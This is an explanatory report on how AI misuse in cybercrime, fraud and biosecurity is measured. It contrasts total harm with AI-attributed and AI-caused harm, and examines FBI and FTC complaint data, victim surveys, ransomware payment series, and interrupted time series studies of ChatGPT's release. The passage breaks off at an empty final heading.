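# Measuring AI misuse: total harm rates and AI-attributed cases in cybercrime, fraud and biosecurity

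## What is the difference between total harm, AI-attributed harm and AI-caused harm?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm, for example to break into computers, defraud people or prepare a biological attack. Researchers measure it in two main ways. They can track the total amount of one kind of harm, such as the money fraudsters take in a year, and look for a change as AI tools spread. Or they can collect individual cases in which somebody found that an offender had used AI. The two methods often give different results, largely because they measure different quantities.

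### Ransomware, online fraud and biological misuse

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts the files on a victim's computers, making the files and the systems that rely on them unusable. The criminals then demand payment to decrypt the files. They often copy the data too, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that they threaten to sell or leak it if the victim does not pay.

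Online fraud works by deceiving a person, usually without any break-in. Maras, in *AI crime*, an overview published by a United Nations crime research institute, gives examples: fake websites that collect personal details, investment schemes in which the criminal first befriends the target, and phone calls from a supposed grandchild who is in trouble and needs money at once. AI can write the website and the script and imitate the grandchild's voice. Hacking and fraud also enable each other. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, note that thieves carry out most data breaches to get personal information, which they resell for use in fraud.

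Biological misuse is the deliberate use of a germ or toxin as a weapon, including the work of obtaining and producing it. AI systems can explain laboratory procedures and help fix failed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it is uncertain how much this helps a would-be attacker, because an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

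In June 2026 officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was about to make hacking far more powerful, as Reuters reported in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). By November, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) listed criminal misuse among the AI risks that had already done tangible harm. But the evidence that criminals use AI is much stronger than the evidence about what difference it makes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI in their operations, but leaves open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. Attacks may have risen because of AI, or defenders may have become better at detecting them.

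### Harm that involves AI and harm that AI causes

The total harm rate covers all incidents or losses of one kind in a period, whether or not anyone used AI. Strictly, a rate also needs a measure of exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. If the number of bank frauds doubles while the number of people banking online also doubles, banking has not necessarily become more dangerous.

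AI-involved harm is harm in which an offender used AI at some step, whether or not anyone noticed. AI-attributed harm is harm that a victim, investigator, company or database has labelled as involving AI. The label can be wrong, because people miss AI that was used and sometimes suspect AI that wasn't. For example, a grandmother who thought she heard her grandson on the phone may blame a cloned voice when the caller was a good mimic.

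AI-caused harm is the part of total harm that would not have happened without AI. If a fraudster would have taken $1,000 from someone without AI but takes $5,000 with it, AI caused $4,000 of the loss. Researchers can estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened without AI, but they cannot observe it. For a whole country or year, they estimate a baseline, which is the level of harm they would expect without the AI effect they want to measure.

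A further term, uplift, describes what AI does for the offender. It is the increase in success, speed, scale or damage that comes from using AI instead of the next best tool. The comparison with the next best tool matters, since a fraudster without AI still has search engines, translation software and ready-made kits. Biologists who test for uplift usually compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains a formula for uplift in the volume of attacks:

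Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, at baseline)

Suppose 100 attackers would each make 10 attempts without AI, while 120 attackers each make 15 with it. Attempts rise by 80%, from 1,000 to 1,800, so the volume uplift is 1.8. Harm does not necessarily rise by as much. If spam filters catch all the extra messages, victims lose no more than before.

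These quantities are easily confused. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026), a machine-written entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, presents the entire 389% rise as AI-caused. But the figure, which comes from a report by the security company Fortinet, covers ransomware victims of every sort, so it measures a change in total harm. AI may have contributed a lot or very little to that rise, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much.

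### Why use and cause come apart

Many crimes that involve AI would have happened without it. Cybercrime was already an industry before chatbots arrived, with automated tools and ready-made components for sale. According to research summarised by the University of Edinburgh, AI mostly helps offenders who already have skills. If a gang that sent a million fraudulent emails a month from templates now has a chatbot write them, all of those emails count as AI-involved, even though the gang may not have gained any extra victims.

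Epidemiologists have worked on the same problem for decades, because a person can be exposed to several things that would each have made them ill. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of case. In an etiologic case, the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did. In an excess case, the person would not have had the disease by the end of the study if they had not been exposed. Excess cases are a subset of etiologic cases.

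If a fraudster uses AI to cheat someone in March, and would otherwise have cheated the same person without it in June, AI has brought the fraud forward without adding to that year's total. Courts may still treat AI as a cause, because their test, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes it, also covers events that would otherwise have happened later. Annual crime statistics need a stricter test that counts only crimes that would not otherwise have happened that year, which makes the AI-caused number smaller.

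The opposite mismatch, in which AI makes a crime possible but leaves no sign of its use, is just as plausible. For example, an offender who speaks no German might use AI to write fraudulent emails to German pensioners. The fraud would not have happened without AI, but the victims see only a well-written email, and the better the writing, the less reason they have to suspect AI. There may be no evidence on the offender's side either. If the offender used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, its developer has no record of what the offender did with it.

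For this reason, a lack of recorded cases proves little. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the stage before anyone has recorded a particular AI harm "No Evidenced Occurrence", and warns against reading it as proof that the harm is absent.

### An invented example

A hypothetical country records 1,000 frauds in one year and 1,100 in the next. In the first year, nobody there uses AI. In the second, offenders use it in 300 frauds, and victims or investigators recognise it in 90 of them. Without AI, 80 of the 300 would not have taken place. Banks' own AI systems prevent 60 frauds that would otherwise have succeeded. Causes unrelated to AI, such as a recession, add another 80.

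The new total is therefore 1,000 + 80 (unrelated causes) + 80 (offenders' use of AI) − 60 (banks' use of AI) = 1,100.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much did fraud change? | +100 |
| In how many frauds did someone recognise AI? | 90 |
| How many frauds happened only because offenders had AI? | 80 |
| How did AI, on both sides together, change the number of frauds? | +20 |

All four answers are correct, but to different questions. A minister deciding how many more police officers to hire needs the first. A company studying how offenders use its product will start from the 90 cases, and a lawmaker asking what would happen if offenders lost access to AI needs the 80. The +20 would matter to someone assessing the spread of AI as a whole, including banks' systems.

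The 90 AI-attributed frauds and the 80 AI-caused frauds need not be the same ones, so it is a mistake to treat one number as an estimate of the other, even though they are close. If investigators were no better at spotting decisive uses of AI than trivial ones, they would recognise 30% of each (90 in 300). Only 24 of the 80 AI-caused frauds would then be labelled as AI-attributed. The other 66 labelled frauds would have happened without AI, and 56 AI-caused frauds would go unrecognised.

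Whether the total rises or falls also does not show what offenders gained from AI. If the banks' systems had prevented 180 frauds instead of 60, the total would have fallen to 980, but offenders would still have committed 80 frauds that they could not have committed without AI.

### The comparison with excess deaths

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments counted deaths in two ways that closely resemble the two approaches to measuring AI misuse. One was the number of deaths that doctors had certified as due to the disease. The other was the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times, which demographers call excess deaths.

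Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported 5.42 million deaths due to COVID-19. Many places had too few tests, and countries followed different rules for certifying a cause of death. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* records that doctors also disagreed about when an infected person's death should count as a death from the disease. The same dispute arises over whether AI caused a crime in which the offender used it.

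Excess deaths are also a net figure. Some countries had fewer deaths than expected in certain months, partly because the flu seasons of 2020 and 2021 were milder, and this decrease offset some of the deaths from COVID-19. In the invented country, the 60 frauds that banks prevented lower the total in the same way.

The method's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its expected number. Msemburi and colleagues first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany. They then found that their expected number was too low because of an adjustment to older death counts and the curve they had fitted to those counts. With unadjusted data and a straight trend line, the estimate dropped to 122,000. Similarly, in the fraud example, using last year's 1,000 frauds as the baseline gives an excess of 100, while expecting 1,080 because of the recession gives an excess of 20.

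Both counts are harder to make for crime than for deaths. Countries with good registers record nearly every death, whereas many victims of fraud never report it. Offenders also change tools when a company closes their accounts and switch targets when banks improve their checks, and they have good reason to hide how they work. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) faced these difficulties when they applied methods from epidemiology to AI harms in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Their framework compares the growth of a harm with the growth of exposure to it, which suits harms that build up through ordinary, recorded use. They point out that attackers "declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". For cyberattacks, and for scams that use deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), they could not determine whether harm was growing faster or slower than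 exposure.

### The case for each approach

Supporters of measuring total harm can point out that a fraudster can hide the use of a chatbot, but the victim will usually notice the missing money. A survey that asks people what they lost can therefore include AI-caused fraud that no investigator would ever recognise, and nobody has to agree on what counts as an AI crime. The total also reflects the benefits of defenders' use of AI, which a list of AI crimes leaves out by design. Lukosiute and colleagues consider it possible that AI's net effect on cybercrime is favourable, and no list of attacks could show that.

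Even poor data can show a trend. If victims report one fraud in five every year, the count is always far too low, but it rises and falls with the true number. Mengesha and colleagues likewise prefer comparisons between periods to absolute figures, because a constant bias cancels out.

Those who prefer to identify the AI cases can reply that a total is too imprecise to detect effects of the size that matters. Lukosiute and colleagues themselves conclude that data on cybercrime losses are too incomplete to show a gradual AI-driven increase directly. Even perfect records would not always reveal AI's effect. If frauds occur independently, the number in a country with an expected 1,080 a year will vary by about 33 (the square root of 1,080) through chance, which is enough to hide AI's net effect of 20.

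A single well-documented case can also show whether AI made an attack possible, which a trend in total harm leaves open. If police recover an offender's chat logs and find someone with no programming skill asking an AI system for every line of a piece of ransomware, they have good grounds for thinking that the attack would not have happened without AI. Maras observes that known cases reveal methods, targets and sometimes perpetrators, though not how widespread such crime is. With that information, a company can close the account behind an attack and a bank can warn its customers about a new scam script without waiting for the annual statistics. The argument for studying individual cases is even stronger for biological attacks, which are so rare that there is hardly a total to track. A government that waited for the total to rise would act only after an attack it wanted to prevent.

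## How well is the total amount of cybercrime and fraud known?

Nobody has a complete total for cybercrime or online fraud. Police forces publish figures on the complaints that victims choose to make. Survey researchers ask random samples of people or firms what happened to them. Security companies count the victims ransomware groups name online, trace cryptocurrency payments to criminals, and pool data on the break-ins they and others have investigated. The resulting figures can differ by a factor of ten or more, and sometimes one rises while another falls.

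### Complaints to the police

The most widely quoted figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where victims of online crime, most of them American, report to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, including 22,364 that mentioned AI. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, up 26% from $16.6 billion in 2024. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives a 2024 total of 859,532 complaints, so complaints rose by 17% and the average loss per complaint by about 7%. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the 2025 losses, and its growth for nearly half of the increase.

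People file complaints with the FBI through an online form. According to the FBI, police often direct victims to the form, so the number of complaints depends partly on what local officers tell people to do. FBI analysts then review complaints where they think it appropriate, adjust the stated loss and assign a crime type. Some people file more than once, and analysts remove duplicate losses as far as they can. The figures can also change as investigations proceed.

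Each complaint gets only one crime type, which makes the figures for single crimes harder to interpret than the overall total. If someone answers a phishing message (a fake message that asks for passwords or personal details) and then loses their savings in a bogus investment scheme, the complaint counts as either phishing or investment fraud. Between 2023 and 2025 phishing complaints fell by 36%, from 298,878 to 191,561, while complaints about most other crimes rose. Criminals may have sent fewer phishing messages, people may have tired of reporting them, or analysts may have filed more of the complaints under the crimes that the phishing led to.

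The ransomware figures are the weakest. The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million, a figure it describes as "artificially low". The total normally leaves out lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and the cost of outside specialists to repair systems. Some firms state no loss, and others report directly to an FBI field office, so IC3 doesn't count them.

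### How many victims report

The FBI cannot tell from its own complaints how many victims do not report. Lukosiute and colleagues collected several estimates of the share who do. A former head of IC3 estimated that 10% to 12% of American victims reported in 2016, though the basis for that figure is unclear. Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate for fraud at about 14%, and the rate for businesses appears to be between 10% and 18%. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* also uses 14%, which comes from a US government survey of fraud victims in 2017, and cites other studies with rates as low as 4% or 5%.

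beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation's estimate of $148.2 billion in losses for 2025. The Federation multiplied the FBI's total for reported losses by about seven, on the basis that only 14% of victims report. This works only if victims who don't report lose as much, on average, as those who do, but someone who loses $50,000 has a much stronger reason to report it than someone who loses $50.

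Suppose that of 100 victims, the 14 who report the crime lost $10,000 each and the 86 who don't lost $1,000 each. The true total is $226,000. Multiplying the reported $140,000 by 100/14 to account for unreported cases gives $1 million, more than four times the true total.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency with its own complaint system, also faces under-reporting. It received about 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). Its latest estimate that adjusts for under-reporting is for 2024, with an upper end of $195.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

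That upper end deserves caution because the FTC's range is very wide. People aged 60 and over reported losses of $2.4 billion in 2024. The FTC estimated their true losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The difference between those two figures comes only from the method of calculation.

### Asking victims directly

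Victimisation surveys cover crimes that victims never reported. Researchers ask a random sample of people or firms about the crimes they experienced in a set period. They can then estimate how common a crime is and what it costs a typical victim.

The British government runs such a survey every year. In 2025 it questioned 2,180 businesses, and 43% had noticed a cyber breach or attack in the previous twelve months, according to Lukosiute and colleagues. Only about 16% of the affected businesses had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files, and their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. In the United States, Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked roughly 10,000 adults in 2020 whether they had fallen victim to any of six crimes, including card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. They used everyday language so that people would recognise what had happened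 to them.

Even a large survey includes few people with serious losses. In the American data, the six crimes cost the average adult about $49 a year, of which bank and card fraud makes up $38. Only 1.08% of respondents, or roughly 108 people, had lost money to such fraud. A count of that size varies by about 10 through chance (the square root of 108), so researchers repeating the survey could easily miss a rise of a fifth in bank and card fraud.

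Large firms cause a similar problem in the British survey. Fewer than 80 of the businesses that supplied cost figures had 250 or more employees, and some British companies have over 100,000. The average could change depending on whether one of these very large companies is in the sample. In an Australian survey, one average loss is based on just 40 people.

Respondents can also be wrong. Nobody checks their answers against bank records, and they may report a loss that the bank later refunds or disagree about what counts as a cost. Surveys also go out of date. The American one did not ask about investment fraud, which has since become the largest source of losses reported to the FBI. Surveys are still the better guide to how much crime there is, because they reach people who never file a complaint, but complaint figures come out every year and cover many more cases.

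### Collections of investigated incidents

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes an annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools incidents from its own investigators and from outside contributors such as police forces and security firms. Such collections contain details that a complaint form rarely captures, such as how an intruder got in and how long they stayed. They are much less suitable for estimating a total, because each contributor knows only about the incidents that reach it, and the count can rise when a new contributor joins even if crime does not.

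The incidents that reach a collection also tend to be serious. A hospital group that loses millions of patient records will probably have to disclose the breach, while a plumber with an infected laptop will not. Lukosiute and colleagues call this severity selection bias, and one of the estimates they reviewed shows how badly it can distort a total. In 2018 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, took about 900 incidents from a commercial database, calculated the share of revenue each victim had lost, and applied those shares to whole industries, as if every firm had suffered an attack as bad as those in the database. The result was $22.5 trillion a year, or about 22% of the world's economic output. That would be absurdly high as a measure of actual losses, but the researchers were estimating how much was at risk.

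### GovAI's estimate of $500 billion a year

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, a non-profit organisation that studies AI policy. They wanted a baseline for cybercrime against which AI companies and governments could judge an increase. They reviewed 27 estimates, 20 of which they had calculated themselves from other people's data. For their own figure they relied mainly on the British and American surveys. The reasoning follows a formula:

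Total cost = the sum, over all types of crime, of (average cost per incident × number of potential victims × victimisation rate)

The victimisation rate is the share of potential victims who suffer the crime in a year. Cost here means the money criminals take, plus what is spent on responding to attacks and preventing them. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out lost sales, stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations because these are hard to measure.

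For businesses, they start from the British survey:

1. Multiplying 43% (businesses with a breach) by 16% (those with a bad outcome) and by £8,260 gives £568, or about $726, for the average British business.
2. The survey asks only about the cost of the worst incident, so they multiply by 3 to cover the others.
3. Britain has 1.4 million businesses with employees.
4. They multiply by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale up from the British economy to the world's.

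The product is about $175 billion, which Lukosiute and colleagues report as roughly $200 billion. The weakest step is the multiplication by 3. British firms that noticed any attack had about 20 in the year, so the true multiplier could be anywhere from 1, if only the worst attack did damage, to 20, if all were equally bad. Those extremes would give totals of $59 billion and $1.2 trillion. They choose a low multiplier because a single bad incident probably accounts for much of a firm's annual loss. That judgement seems reasonable, but no data support the exact figure.

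The calculation for individuals starts from the $49 that the average American adult lost to the six crimes. Lukosiute and colleagues raise it by 25% for inflation, divide by 30% because the six crimes made up about 30% of the crimes that individuals suffered, and multiply by 267 million American adults. They then multiply by 3.8, the ratio of the world's economy to that of the United States, to get a total of about $207 billion.

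The 30% is open to question. It comes from older FBI complaints, and by 2024 the share had dropped to 14% as other frauds grew. Lukosiute and colleagues list 14% among their inputs but use 30% in the formula. With 14%, losses to individuals would come to about $444 billion. Both percentages are also shares of complaints rather than losses, so dividing by either one assumes that the missing crimes cost as much on average as the six in the survey. But investment fraud averaged about $118,500 per complaint in the FBI data for 2025, nearly six times the average for all crimes.

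The last component is spending on prevention. Market research firms estimate that worldwide spending on cybersecurity was between $155 billion and $244 billion in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues use $200 billion and assume that half went to prevention and half to responding to attacks, which the business figure already covers.

The total is about $500 billion a year, made up of $200 billion for businesses, $200 billion for individuals and $100 billion for prevention, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using 14% instead of 30% would raise the central figure to about $740 billion, which is still within that interval.

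As a check, Lukosiute and colleagues also estimated worldwide losses from FBI complaints. They multiplied the $16.6 billion that victims reported for 2024 by 3.8 to scale from the United States to the world, then divided by the share of losses they assumed victims report. They calculated the results for shares of 90% and 10%, and the same arithmetic gives the other two rows.

| Assumed share reported | Implied losses worldwide |
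|---|---|
| 90% | $70 billion |
| 14% | $450 billion |
| 10% | $630 billion |
| 5% | $1.3 trillion |

Every row uses the same FBI data, so the whole difference comes from an assumption about people who did not complain. The check also covers only money that went to criminals, which is about $275 billion of the survey-based estimate. That amount would match the FBI data if victims reported 23% of their losses. That percentage is higher than most estimates of the share of victims who report, as expected if people with large losses are more likely to complain.

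The surveys and the FBI data therefore both indicate that cybercrime costs the world roughly hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This rules out published estimates in the tens of trillions, and probably those in the tens of billions. But if AI raised the total by 10%, the extra $50 billion would be small compared with the $900 billion range of uncertainty.

### Ransomware: more victims named, no more money paid

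Ransomware groups leave two kinds of public trace. Many run a leak site, where they name victims to press them to pay. Most demand payment in cryptocurrency, whose transactions are public but don't show the owners' names. Companies such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs work out which accounts belong to criminals and add up the money those accounts receive.

Leak-site postings and ransom payments diverged sharply in 2025. Chainalysis reported that claimed victims rose by 50% while payments fell by 8% (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). TRM Labs counted over 40% more leak-site postings while payments held steady at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). Analysts at Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, monitored more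 than 70 leak sites to produce a longer series, published in *The State of Ransomware* (2026).

| Series | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims on leak sites, first quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2025 (Check Point Research) | 977 | 2,285 | +134% |
| Victims on leak sites, first quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 (Check Point Research) | 2,285 | 2,122 | −7% |
| Ransomware complaints, 2024 to 2025 (FBI) | 3,156 | 3,611 | +14% |
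| Ransom payments, 2024 to 2025 (Chainalysis) | $892 million | $820 million | −8% |

These series can move apart because a victim who pays promptly may never appear on a leak site. Roughly:

Victims named = attacks × share of victims who refuse to pay

Total payments = attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

Suppose ransomware groups attack 1,000 firms in each of two years and name only those that refuse to pay. If half refuse in the first year and three-quarters in the second, the number of named victims rises by 50%, from 500 to 750, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. The number of firms that pay falls from 500 to 250, so total payments halve if the average ransom stays the same. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* also raises the possibility that a rise in named victims could mean fewer victims are paying.

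Something like this has probably happened, though it is hard to say how much of the rise it explains. Lagonsin (2026), in *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record*, reports that the share of victims who pay fell from 85% in 2019 to about 23% in 2026, as firms kept better backups. Regulators have also made payment less attractive, and victims have learned that criminals often break their promise to delete stolen data, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The median ransom paid rose from $12,738 to $59,556 in 2025, which helps explain why total payments hardly changed.

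Leak sites are also unreliable because criminals write them. An incident response firm told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims in 2025 or copied names from rivals' sites. A single campaign can also distort a comparison. In early 2025, the group Cl0p named about 390 victims in one burst after a mass attack on users of the Cleo file-transfer software. The number of listed victims fell 7% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, but Check Point Research finds a 5% rise when it excludes Cl0p from both years. Leak sites listed 2,139 victims in the second quarter of 2026, 33% more than a year earlier, and Check Point Research describes the third quarter as a record.

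Payment figures are harder for criminals to fake, but complete figures arrive late. Chainalysis first estimated ransomware payments for 2024 at $813 million, then raised this to $892 million over the following year as it linked more accounts to ransomware groups. It expects its $820 million estimate for 2025 to rise to $900 million or more for the same reason. The reported 8% fall compares the first estimate for 2025 with the revised one for 2024, whereas the first estimates for both years show a rise of about 1%. Revisions can be larger for cryptocurrency crime as a whole, where the company's estimate for a given year has grown by 25% on average from one edition to the next, according to Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

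Payments also measure what criminals earn, which can be far less than what victims lose. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage. That is three times the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year, and 77 times the ransomware losses in the FBI's report.

### When a trend is more reliable than a total

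Under-reporting distorts a trend only if the share of losses that victims report changes:

1 + growth in reported losses = (1 + growth in true losses) × (1 + growth in the share reported)

If the share stays constant, the last term equals 1 and reported losses grow as fast as true losses, however small the share is.

The share of losses that victims report can change. If they reported 14% of their losses in 2024 and 17.6% in 2025, the whole 26% increase in the FBI's total could have come from better reporting. A publicity campaign might raise the share, as might a bank that starts telling its customers to file a complaint. The Consumer Federation's estimate can't show whether reporting improved, because it multiplies the FBI's total by the same number each year. According to PYMNTS, an FTC official told Congress that the growth in reported fraud came largely from people who had lost $100,000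 or more, so a change in how often this fairly small group reports losses could change the total substantially.

The FTC's fraud reports, which have different weaknesses from the FBI's complaint data, rose 15% between 2024 and 2025, from 2.6 million to about 3 million. This is close to the 17% rise in FBI complaints, which makes a mistake at either agency a less likely explanation for the increase. But both counts would also rise if people generally became more willing to complain, and the same fraud may appear in both because the FTC also takes complaints from partner organisations. A survey that asked the same questions every year would be a better test, since its results would not depend on who decides to complain.

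Large changes over several years are easier to trust. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, which is still a fourfold increase after allowing 25% for inflation. Better reporting could explain all of that increase only if the share of losses that victims report had also quadrupled, for example from 14% to about 56%. No estimate of reporting rates is close to 56%, so Americans almost certainly lost more to online crime in 2025 than in 2020.

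## Can a rise in total harm be traced to AI?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that AI raised the total amount of cybercrime or fraud. Losses have grown quickly since chatbots became widely available, but they were growing quickly before that too, and much else changed in the same years. The usual test is to check whether a harm rate departed from its earlier trend after an AI tool came out. Two pairs of researchers applied this test to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and reached opposite conclusions.

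### The interrupted time series model

An interrupted time series is a method for testing whether a trend changes level or slope after a dated event. Health researchers often use it when they cannot run a randomised trial. They fit one equation to the whole series, here written for weekly crime reports:

Reports in a week = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the event + ε

- β₀ is the level at the start of the series.
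- β₁ is the growth per week before the event.
- "After" equals 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the size of the jump at the event.
- "Time since the event" stays at 0 until the event and then counts the weeks, so β₃ is the change in weekly growth.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained in that week.

The counterfactual is the old trend line, β₀ + β₁ × time, extended past the event. The estimated effect k weeks after the event is β₂ + β₃ × k, the gap between this line and the one fitted to the data after the event.

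No term in the equation measures AI use. "After" only marks a date, so β₂ and β₃ include the effect of everything that changed around that time.

### Luu and Samuel's study of ChatGPT's release

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, fitted this equation to two databases. Chainabuse, a website where people report cryptocurrency scams, supplied 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023. AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses used to attack their computers, supplied 464 million reports from January 2022 to October 2023.

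| Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Scam reports per week | Reported addresses per week |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 529 | 3,931,000 |
| Weekly growth before ChatGPT | +4.2 | +14,110 |
| Jump at the release | +722 (416 to 1,028) | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) |
| Change in weekly growth | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,961) |

ChatGPT came out about 100 weeks into the scam series, when the old trend would have given about 950 reports a week, so a jump of 722 is a 76% rise. By the end of the data, the fitted line reaches about 2,320 reports a week, roughly double the 1,140 on the old trend.

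The number of malicious addresses jumped by about 24% and then stopped growing, but the confidence interval for the change in slope includes zero, so the slowdown could be due to chance. Luu and Samuel suggest that criminals quickly took up AI to write text and code, and that public awareness and better defences may then have limited the damage. They warn against treating the results as proof of causation.

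Luu and Samuel's second model makes the scam result less certain. Busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, with a correlation of about 0.65 from one week to the next, so the 145 weeks of data contain only as much information as roughly 31 independent weeks (145 × (1 − 0.65) ÷ (1 + 0.65)). The second model, in an appendix, uses a method called ARIMA to allow for this and also adjusts for the price of Bitcoin. The estimated jump hardly changed, at 700 reports a week, but its interval widened to between 58 and 1,342, and the change in slope was no longer statistically significant.

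The scam data also contain a discrepancy. In an ordinary regression of this kind, the fitted weekly values should add up to the number of reports in the data, which is 281,115. The published coefficients give about 166,000, so the weekly series may leave out many of the reports.

### Other explanations for the jump

The growth of Chainabuse could explain much of the rise in scam reports. The site opened on 18 May 2022, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (2022). Luu and Samuel's series starts in January 2021, so about 72 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT predate the site. Someone must have imported those reports or entered them later. The pre-ChatGPT trend therefore mostly describes the period before the site's launch, and reports to a new site that was gaining users would have risen above that trend even if the number of scams had stayed the same.

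AbuseIPDB has a similar weakness. Firms can connect their security systems to it and send reports automatically, so the count can rise when more firms connect.

The cryptocurrency market was also in crisis. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Customers who had lost access to their money were obvious targets for fake recovery services, and the scandal may have made other people more likely to report old losses. Adjusting for the price of Bitcoin would not remove these effects. Because the two events were so close together and the data are weekly, it is hardly possible to separate their effects in the model.

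A sudden jump also doesn't fit the way offenders would probably adopt a new tool. They would have to learn it and use it on victims, who would then have to notice the fraud and report it. Investment scammers often befriend their targets first, which takes time. Gradual adoption should appear mainly as a steeper slope, but the steeper slope was no longer statistically significant in the ARIMA model.

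*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, records AI-related terms from as early as April 2018, so ChatGPT's release isn't a clear starting point either. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams, describes the growing availability of another tool, phishing kits, which let unskilled offenders set up fake sites and messages cheaply.

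A control series would have helped to separate these explanations. Luu and Samuel mention that one would strengthen the method, but they did not include it. A simpler check would be to rerun the model with false release dates for ChatGPT, such as June or early November 2022. If either date produced a jump of similar size, there would be little reason to attribute the original jump to ChatGPT.

### Phishing totals and the closure of Freenom

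Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for the same effect in phishing. Lukošiūtė later co-wrote GovAI's $500 billion estimate. They reasoned that phishing should have surged after November 2022 if chatbot writing was valuable to criminals. The FBI recorded no notable increase in complaints in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports of phishing sites, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop.

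The number of phishing sites fell by 38%, from a record 1,624,144 in the first quarter of 2023 to 999,956 in the third, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023*. APWG attributes the drop to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails is probably not what limits phishing. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case better prose would be of little use to those scammers.

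The closure of Freenom is good evidence that cheap domain names mattered, but much weaker evidence that AI did not. APWG counts phishing sites, so its count would not necessarily change if AI doubled the share of visitors who typed in their passwords. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell between 2023 and 2025, but losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million, and the average loss per complaint rose from $63 to $1,127. AI might have contributed to this increase, as might a change in how analysts sort complaints.

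APWG suspected in 2024 that its count was falling partly because email providers had made phishing harder to report, so part of the later decline may not reflect a drop in phishing.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI, in which case phishing would rise later. Phishing was nearly flat between 2024 and 2025, at 3.76 million and 3.8 million attacks (APWG, 2026). June 2026 then had the highest monthly total since April 2023 (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026). In a second series, Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, attacks rose by 41% between February–April and May–July 2026. This pattern fits slow adoption of AI, but a rise three years later doesn't confirm it, because the prediction that phishing will rise at some point is too vague.

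### Why the two comparisons disagree

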